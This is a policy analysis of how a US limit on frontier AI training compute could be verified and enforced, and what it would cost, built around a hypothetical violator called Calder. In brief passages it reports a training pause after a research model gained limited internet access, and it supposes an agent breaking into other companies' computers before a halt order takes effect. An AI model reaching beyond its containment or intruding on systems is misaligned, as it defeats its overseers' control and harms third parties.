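| Method | What it can confirm | What it can miss | In place in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | What the company says it did | Anything the company leaves out | For safety plans and incidents, not planned runs |
| Whistleblowers | That a secret run exists, and who ordered it | Anything insiders won't report | California protects some employees |
| Resident auditors | Whether internal records match the declaration | Records the company withholds | Only where a company agrees |
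| Cloud companies' reports | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | What the chips computed; data centres that developers own | No general duty |
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they should be | How the owner uses them | No |
| Satellites and power records | That a large data centre exists and is running | What it computes; small or disguised sites | Partly, through private researchers |
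| On-site inspection | Whether a declared run took place as described | Runs at other sites | No power to enter for this purpose |

The Hugging Face attack shows the weakness of relying on company reports. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the victim disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. A secret training run has no victim to report it.

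Outside reviewers can test a report's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions. But a reviewer who sees only documents about a declared training run is unlikely to discover an undeclared one.

An engineer who worked on the second run could quickly reveal it. Congress could encourage this by offering rewards like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

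Placing auditors inside the company is the most promising new method. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to redact information in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

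A similar team at Calder could ask why the model kept improving after its declared training had ended. But Anthropic withholds customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture from METR. The architectural details may include the number of weights, and without that number auditors could count FLOP only from the chip records. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

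The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, wants officials to be able to check the companies' claims themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

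In Calder's case the cloud company has the best evidence, because renting 250,000 chips for 93 days produces a very large bill. The company could not tell from the bill whether Calder was training a model or answering customers' questions. If Calder had used its own chips, there would be no bill, and the regulator would need a registry to know the chips existed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners but located the facilities of only 15%. A registry of new chips should be feasible, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones.

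Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or supermarket from above, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a determined owner might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Hidden sites are a serious problem for a very strict cap, but a much smaller one for a pace limit that starts from today's largest models. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in 28 hours. They would need ten years to reach Calder's limit of 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms would make hidden sites more of a problem over time.

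Inspectors inside a data centre can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. An inspector picks one copy, repeats the next stretch of training on the same data, and compares the result with the next copy. Tamper-proof meters can also record how much power the chips use and how they communicate, but not the calculation itself. Chips could eventually enforce a limit on their own, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board found no agreement on when. Experts' estimates ranged from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never.

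### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business refused to let a federal safety inspector into the working area. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. This kind of warrant is easier to get than a police warrant, because the agency need only show that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. A judge can issue one without warning the company.

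Inspectors may enter businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, needs surprise inspections, and has a law that limits the time, place and scope of those inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that frontier training does pose such a risk. Developers would reply that nobody has regulated AI closely until now, and at present they would probably win.

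Even without that exception, the regulator could require the cloud company to hand over its billing records, since customers usually have no Fourth Amendment claim to records that another business holds. It could also photograph Calder's buildings from the air, as the Environmental Protection Agency lawfully did at a chemical plant in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). And it could demand Calder's own records, provided Calder could have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faced a penalty for refusing.

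Congress could also make access a condition of a permit. Nuclear power plants must give resident federal inspectors office space and immediate access, and the SAFE AI Act would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies. In Calder's case, though, a judge would probably issue a warrant within a day based on the bill for 250,000 undeclared chips.

### The order to stop

Calder's second run adds about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day and takes the model over the limit on day 22. If inspectors discover the breach on day 60, none of the halt powers in the main bills clearly applies, because those powers require the model to be dangerous and Calder has only exceeded the limit. Congress would have to add a power to stop any run that exceeds it.

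Such an order could take effect within hours, as the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 did. If the law required a judge to issue the order, as Anthropic's AEGIS draft does for halting a model, a federal court could issue a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing from Calder. That order could last up to 14 days, and the judge could extend it once for a similar period. A longer injunction would require a hearing.

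The technical step can be even faster. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Calder would use about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, and about 2,500 times as much during a one-day wait for a judge. That day would add only half a percent to the model's total compute, so a compute limit can allow time for a short court procedure. But even 35 seconds may be too long if an agent is breaking into other companies' computers. WLRN reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down.

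After the chips stop, Calder still has a model trained with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the order must also forbid the company to use, sell or copy it. Inspectors can watch Calder delete the weights but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy.

The law must also keep the unlawful run out of Calder's baseline. Had Calder finished the run and the regulator counted it, Calder's limit for the following year would be 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, so breaking the rule would have raised its limit. The regulator could instead subtract Calder's excess from the following year's limit, much as the American acid rain programme does with power plants. A plant that exceeds its sulphur dioxide allowance has to pay a fixed sum for each excess ton and make up the same amount the next year.

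### Fines and prison

New York's RAISE Act allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would charge the same amount for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from a securities filing, so a $1 million fine would be about 0.006% of one quarter's revenue. Calder's undeclared run would cost about $1.1 billion if each chip rented for $2 an hour, and the fine would add about 0.1% to that.

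To deter a company that thinks only about money, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the gain. If the extra training is worth $2 billion to Calder and the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must be more than $4 billion.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that took in $17 billion every quarter, the maximum would be about $2 billion, which is far larger than New York's but half of what Calder's case requires. The EU bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, a twelfth of what it was a year later.

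The Sanders-Casar bill would add prison terms of up to 20 years for the most serious violations. Executives can't pass a prison term on to shareholders, so even a small chance of one may deter them more than a large fine. But a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which would be hard if experts disagreed about how to count the FLOP. The threat of prison might also lead engineers to hide honest mistakes. It would make more sense to reserve prison for deliberate deception and to punish violations lightly when a company reports them promptly and voluntarily. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so anyone at Calder who lied in its declaration could face charges without a new law.

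### Why an agency may need a jury

The Seventh Amendment gives people a right to a jury in many civil cases in federal court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. One of the agency's own judges heard the case, and the SEC imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury. It reasoned that the penalty was meant to punish, which is traditionally a job for courts of law, and that the accusation closely resembled a fraud claim, which juries have decided for centuries.

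*Jarkesy*'s effect on a compute limit is less clear. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let the workplace safety agency fine employers without a jury because Congress had created safety duties that did not exist in the common law. A rule against training above 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP also has no counterpart in the common law. But the *Jarkesy* majority read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly, and a law that relied on it would invite years of litigation over whether the agency enforcing it could impose fines.

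Congress could avoid the problem by having the Commerce Department sue for fines in federal court. A jury would decide whether Calder broke the rule, and the judge could then set the amount. The case might take two or three years, and Calder could train several more models in that time. But *Jarkesy* concerns penalties, so the department could probably still order a halt or suspend a permit through its own procedure. State agencies have more freedom, because the Seventh Amendment does not apply to the states. New York's AI office can fine a company without a jury trial for failing to register, unless state law requires one.

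### The appeal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, software grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights. Calder's best argument on appeal is that producing the attempts should not count as training, because it is the same kind of calculation as answering a customer. If that step took 80% of the compute in the second run, only the other 20% would count. The second run would then have added just 0.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP even if Calder had finished it, for a total of 3.1 × 10²⁷, just under the limit.

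This argument would fail if the rule expressly counted the attempts. If the rule was ambiguous, Calder might avoid the fine but still lose the model. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of a rule on toxic chemicals but threw out the fine because the company had no fair warning of that reading.

The court would first have to decide whether the halt applies during the appeal, weighing Calder's chance of winning, the harm to Calder of waiting, and the public interest. If the court suspended the halt, Calder could sell its model for a year, by which time newer models might have replaced it anyway. If the court left the halt in place and Calder then won, the model would already have lost much of its value. A law with a ceiling should therefore set short deadlines for such appeals.

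### The regulator's staff

CAISI, the likely regulator, receives about $10 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute gets six to eight times as much, depending on the estimate. It has had no permanent leader since the summer, and the administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but nobody in government or industry is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

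Proposals for CAISI's budget range from $20 million to $100 million a year. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise it from $11 million to $28 million, according to budget slides from NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency. A House bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount, as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year through fiscal 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

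Placing a team the size of METR's at each of five frontier developers would take 30 people in total. If each person cost $500,000 a year, the teams would cost $15 million a year, which is more than CAISI's whole current budget but only 15% of $100 million. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because most people with the right experience work for the companies they would inspect. Khan thinks there are so few developers that the government could do the assessments itself, without creating a new industry of private auditors.

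Khan's main criticism is of a plan OpenAI published in June. The plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore hold only when CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of automatically permitting release.

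A fixed compute limit is less exposed to this problem. A staff shortage would make Calder less likely to get caught, but its run would still be illegal. The safety formula is more vulnerable because CAISI would have to test every year whether faster growth was still safe. If the limit lifted whenever CAISI fell behind, developers would have a reason to want a weak regulator. Keeping the previous limit in force until the test was done would instead give them a reason to want a well-staffed one.

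## What a limit would cost developers, and what foreign rivals would gain

A limit would cost developers money even if they all complied with it. They have promised to buy far more computing power than their current sales can pay for, because they expect to train and sell much more capable models.

### What developers have promised to spend

Anthropic has published the most detail because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The operating loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. The net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* attributes $94.3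 billion of it to changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

Anthropic's spending commitments matter more for a growth limit. They total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and about $70 billion is due within 12 months. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in $68 billion over that period, so it has to keep growing or draw on its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

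Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic owes at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, all due "regardless of actual usage". The Amazon agreement runs until 2036. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Either side could cancel an earlier, smaller version of that deal on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

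Data centre owners are spending on a similar scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. R&D World cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capital spending will total about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031.

Google and Meta could absorb the losses from a limit more easily than Anthropic, because they also sell advertising. But Google owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it, so it would share Anthropic's losses. The International Monetary Fund warns that if AI earns less than investors expect, share prices could fall, debts could become harder to repay, and AI companies might not pay one another what they have promised.

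### A sudden ceiling and an announced schedule

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Suppose a developer pays $6 billion a month for compute and uses half of it for training. A ceiling that halves its training overnight would leave $1.5 billion of compute idle each month, or $27 billion over 18 months, unless the developer could sell it to customers. With 18 months' notice, the developer could order less and avoid most of that loss.

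Anthropic warns investors of much the same problem in its prospectus. Its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If growth is slower than expected, the company could run short of cash and face a greater risk of defaulting on its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Unpredictable rules can harm developers even when they last only a few weeks. Anthropic told investors that another order like June's, which took two of its models off the market, could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research.

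But a long notice period would defeat much of a ceiling's purpose. If compute doubles every six months, it would grow eightfold during an 18-month notice period. Developers would also hurry to finish their largest training runs before the deadline.

A pace limit avoids most of this problem because it can start at once without forcing any developer to cut back. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, or about fourfold over the year (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). If its training runs were set to grow at that rate, a limit of 0.5 OOM (3.2-fold) a year would make the largest run 21% smaller than planned after one year and about 38% smaller after two. A level cap at today's size would make it 75% smaller after one year and 94% smaller after two.

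### Selling more and researching less

The AI Futures Project's proposed split of compute would require developers to use 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Developers could continue sales, and nearly all of the cost to them would come from doing less research on more capable models.

Customers would probably get more compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Raising that share to 70% would give them at least 2.6 times as much compute. The increase would be smaller if the law also counted free users as outside customers.

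Revenue might not rise with supply. Short-run estimates that Gan cites suggest that a 1% price cut raises the use of language models by only slightly more than 1%. If every developer doubled the amount it offered, prices would fall by almost half and the industry's revenue would barely change. Demand could respond more over a longer period. Recently, though, Anthropic's customers wanted more than it could supply, and it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity to serve them.

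Customers also want new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak. A company that slowed down alone could quickly lose those customers to a rival with a better model. If a law slowed every American developer, customers would have fewer alternatives, although foreign models would still improve.

The effect on research depends on how much progress a given amount of compute buys. In Gan's model, when researchers have AI models of a given quality, the speed at which they make new models more capable follows a square-root rule:

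pace ∝ √(research share × total compute)

Suppose a developer uses 60% of its compute for capability research, which is one estimate for Anthropic in 2025. Cutting the share to 5% would leave √(5 ÷ 60), or about 29%, of the original pace. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would also advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, in which case about 41% would remain.

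The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If pace were directly proportional to compute, the same cut would leave only 8% of the original pace. If pace varied with compute to the power of 0.3, which Gan also tests, about 47% would remain.

The slowdown would also fade as the developer bought more chips. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. To hold the pace constant, the government would have to halve the permitted share just as often.

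| Months after the rule starts | Pace if the share stays at 5% | Share that would hold the pace at 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 5% |
| 6 | 41% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 58% | 1.25% |
| 18 | 82% | 0.63% |
| 24 | 115% | 0.31% |

After about 21 months, 5% of the larger stock would equal 60% of today's stock. Even the halving schedule would be too loose if better models made each unit of research compute more productive. If productivity doubled, the permitted share would have to fall to a quarter of the figure in the table.

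A deep cut in research compute therefore delays progress less than its size might suggest. In Gan's scenario, a developer that devotes half its compute to capability research needs 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Halving the research share, to 25%, extends the time to 22 months. By the same formula, cutting the share by nine-tenths, to 5%, extends the time to only about 33 months.

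Gan also asks whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays better models, while taking it from customers worsens their current service. In Gan's model, taking it from research does less harm when research uses more than about 64% of compute, because cutting a large share causes less delay. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which supports the AI Futures Project's choice of research. But that 73% includes free users and internal work, so research's share could be below 64%.

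### Who gets the permitted compute

If a law limits the industry's total training compute, somebody has to divide that total among developers. Suppose three developers used 6 × 10²⁷, 3 × 10²⁷ and 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training last year, and the law allows them a combined 6 × 10²⁷ this year.

| Rule | Leader | Second company | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's use | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal caps | 2 | 2 | 2 |
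| Caps based on past use | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Tradable permits based on past use, if the newcomer sells all of its permits to the leader | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0 |

Equal caps would favour the newcomer, which could double its training compute while the leader cut its own by two-thirds. The leader would also lose the most on existing contracts, since it presumably ordered chips for much larger runs. The newcomer might leave some of its allowance unused if it could not afford the compute.

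Caps based on past use favour the leading companies and cut every company by the same 40%. They also preserve last year's ranking, so a newcomer with a better or safer method could not expand without a change in the rules.

Tradable permits favour whichever company can earn the most from the compute. If 0.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would earn the newcomer $300 million and the leader $1.2 billion, both gain if the newcomer sells the leader its permits for that compute at any price between those amounts. Trading therefore lowers the limit's total cost to the industry, although Congress would still need the separate cap on each training run.

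In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits for a different purpose, which is to reduce the energy used to run AI and let universities and small companies earn money from efficient methods. They point out that most large carbon markets give permits away free, partly to stop companies from moving to places with laxer rules. AI developers could likewise move their training abroad. Free permits would reduce the incentive to leave, but if they were allocated by past use, most of the benefit would go to the largest companies. An auction would raise money for the government but favour companies with the most cash.

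Carbon markets more often allocate permits by benchmark than by past emissions. A steelmaker, for example, receives permits according to how much steel it makes and how cleanly an efficient competitor could make it. Under a similar rule, an AI company that doubled its sales could double its permits, so a benchmark would discourage waste but not limit growth.

Bornstein and Bedi expect the main benefit of permits to be more efficient use of compute. They cite DeepSeek, which developed much more efficient methods when American export controls restricted its access to chips. A permit price would likewise reward any developer that got more capability from each FLOP. That would save electricity, but it would also make permits less effective as a safety limit on capability.

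### What voluntary slowdowns show

OpenAI has paused some of its model training twice. Axios reported that the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI used the second pause to improve containment, and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

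Neither pause did obvious commercial damage. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, even though OpenAI's two pauses fell almost entirely within that quarter. This is weak evidence, because customers pay for finished models and a delay in training may not affect sales for months. Still, it shows that a company can stop frontier training for almost two weeks and remain competitive.

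Anthropic is waiting at least six weeks before its next training run. Leaving capacity as expensive as its SpaceX contract idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion. Anthropic can use its chips for customers and experiments in the meantime, so the delay costs it far less and, by Lifland's estimate, gains very little time.

Longer voluntary slowdowns would be much harder to sustain. According to Yeni Safak, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures might let less cautious competitors improve their models faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem with three competing developers. A developer that goes faster improves its chance of commercial leadership but does not weigh the risk that a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' business.

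In this model, the three developers, racing each other, take 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that outperforms experts. They would take 69 months under a rule that bound all of them and that they chose to maximize their joint interests. When only one slows down, the others slow only partway. The White House accord doesn't change the modeled pace, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

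The 69 months should not be read as a forecast, because Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the simulated companies raced at the assumed speed, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The joint interests also leave out what customers would lose. But the result supports the case for a law over promises, since a common rule would let each company keep its position relative to its rivals.

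### How far behind China is

A US law would not stop Chinese developers from advancing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that such models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models may understate their lead.

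Under a limit, American developers would face stronger competition even before China overtook them. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Safak. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which suggests customers pay a large premium for the best models. If a limit froze American models for six months, that premium could shrink quickly.

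The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about a year behind the United States in AI. If American development halted, China would take longer than that to catch up, because Chinese developers would run out of new American methods to copy as they got closer.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. Suppose a rival is six points behind on some capability scale and gains one point a month, 0.8 from copying and 0.2 from its own research. At that speed it would close the gap in six months. But if copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, here 0.8 ÷ 6, or 13%, it adds less and less after the leader stops:

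months to catch up = ln(1 + 0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 6) ≈ 12

If all of the rival's progress came from its own research, it would catch up in six months. The one-year estimate therefore depends on how much Chinese developers copy, which Gan did not measure. Gan's main calculation assumes that 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from copying. Gan chose that share because it reproduces the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the formula explains the estimate but does not confirm it.

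### Whether a lead is worth spending

Supporters of a limit can reply that the United States gains little from a lead it never uses, and that a country a year ahead could spend some months on safety research and still finish first. The AI Futures Project adds that the government could lift the limit if China were about to take the lead. A statute would have to provide for this in advance, because Congress might take longer to repeal the limit than China would need to catch up.

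Better security could also make a country that slows AI development safer from its rivals. American companies cannot yet reliably protect their models from a foreign government's spies, so if they race to build a superhuman model, China might steal it soon afterwards. A company that developed its models more slowly while improving its security might end up with a larger usable lead.

The risk of catastrophe also depends on how a country slows down. Gan simulates a leading country and a rival that keeps racing. When both race, the chance of a catastrophe in either country is 80%. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety, it stays ahead and the chance falls to 41%. Two other rules make a catastrophe more likely than if both countries race. The chance is 97% under a monthly limit on risk, and 87% if developers may use only older models for research. Both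 rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and let the rival catch up.

This counts against the view of the AI Futures Project, which in August preferred a risk limit because it would slow companies most in the late stages. It is not conclusive, because Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes its dangerous development. Under this assumption, a two-year pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7% in the same model, but only to 79% if the slower country still has to finish its own.

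In Gan's model, the leader also cannot cut research indefinitely, because it needs to keep about 0.86% of its compute in capability research to be sure of staying ahead. The halving schedule in the table above would fall below that level after about 15 months. A government could hold the pace constant for a year or so, but would then have to loosen the rule or reach an agreement with China.

### Delay now or restraint later

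A limit would also delay the good that better models could do, such as finding new medicines. Suppose a year's delay led to a million deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who thinks the risk is high could easily accept the delay, but someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that delay would not reduce it, would see no benefit to offset the deaths.

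The benefit of a limit depends on whether developers learn anything useful in the time it provides, because delay also exposes people to each generation of imperfect models for longer. In one case in Gan's paper on safety research, slowing capability research makes a catastrophe more likely if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes.

Waiting for better evidence before imposing a limit has its own drawback. Gan's paper on agreements considers two countries that have paused capability research but continue to acquire chips. One might secretly resume, and the other needs enough time to discover this and respond. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. After one year it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips for the secret project. The countries would therefore have to spend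 more and more on monitoring to prevent cheating.

In Gan's main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to about 32 months. These figures depend on invented values for what each government would gain or lose, but the reason response time shrinks applies more generally. It suggests that a long pause should also restrict the growth of computing capacity, because a limit on research alone would leave more chips available to anyone who broke the agreement.

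Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues more broadly that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Chips could spread to places where nobody can find them, and better algorithms could let developers train dangerous models with less compute. By published estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, it would take 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10²¹ at the faster rate. Eight chips performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could complete the smaller training run in about a week.

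Training a dangerous model would make control much harder even if the developer never released it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models occupy about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could order a company to delete such a model but could not prove to other countries that every copy was gone.

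Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that the analysis relies on. Governments that want only to slow AI somewhat would need less certainty than that treaty requires. Barnett also thinks some of the obstacles can be reversed, such as companies' political influence or a country's refusal to admit inspectors. But nobody can take back a better algorithm once researchers know it, or a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

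The argument supports early preparation more clearly than an immediate ceiling. Governments could start tracking new chips at a fairly low cost, but finding chips that companies have already sold and moved is much harder. Tracking alone would not stop algorithms from improving. Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.
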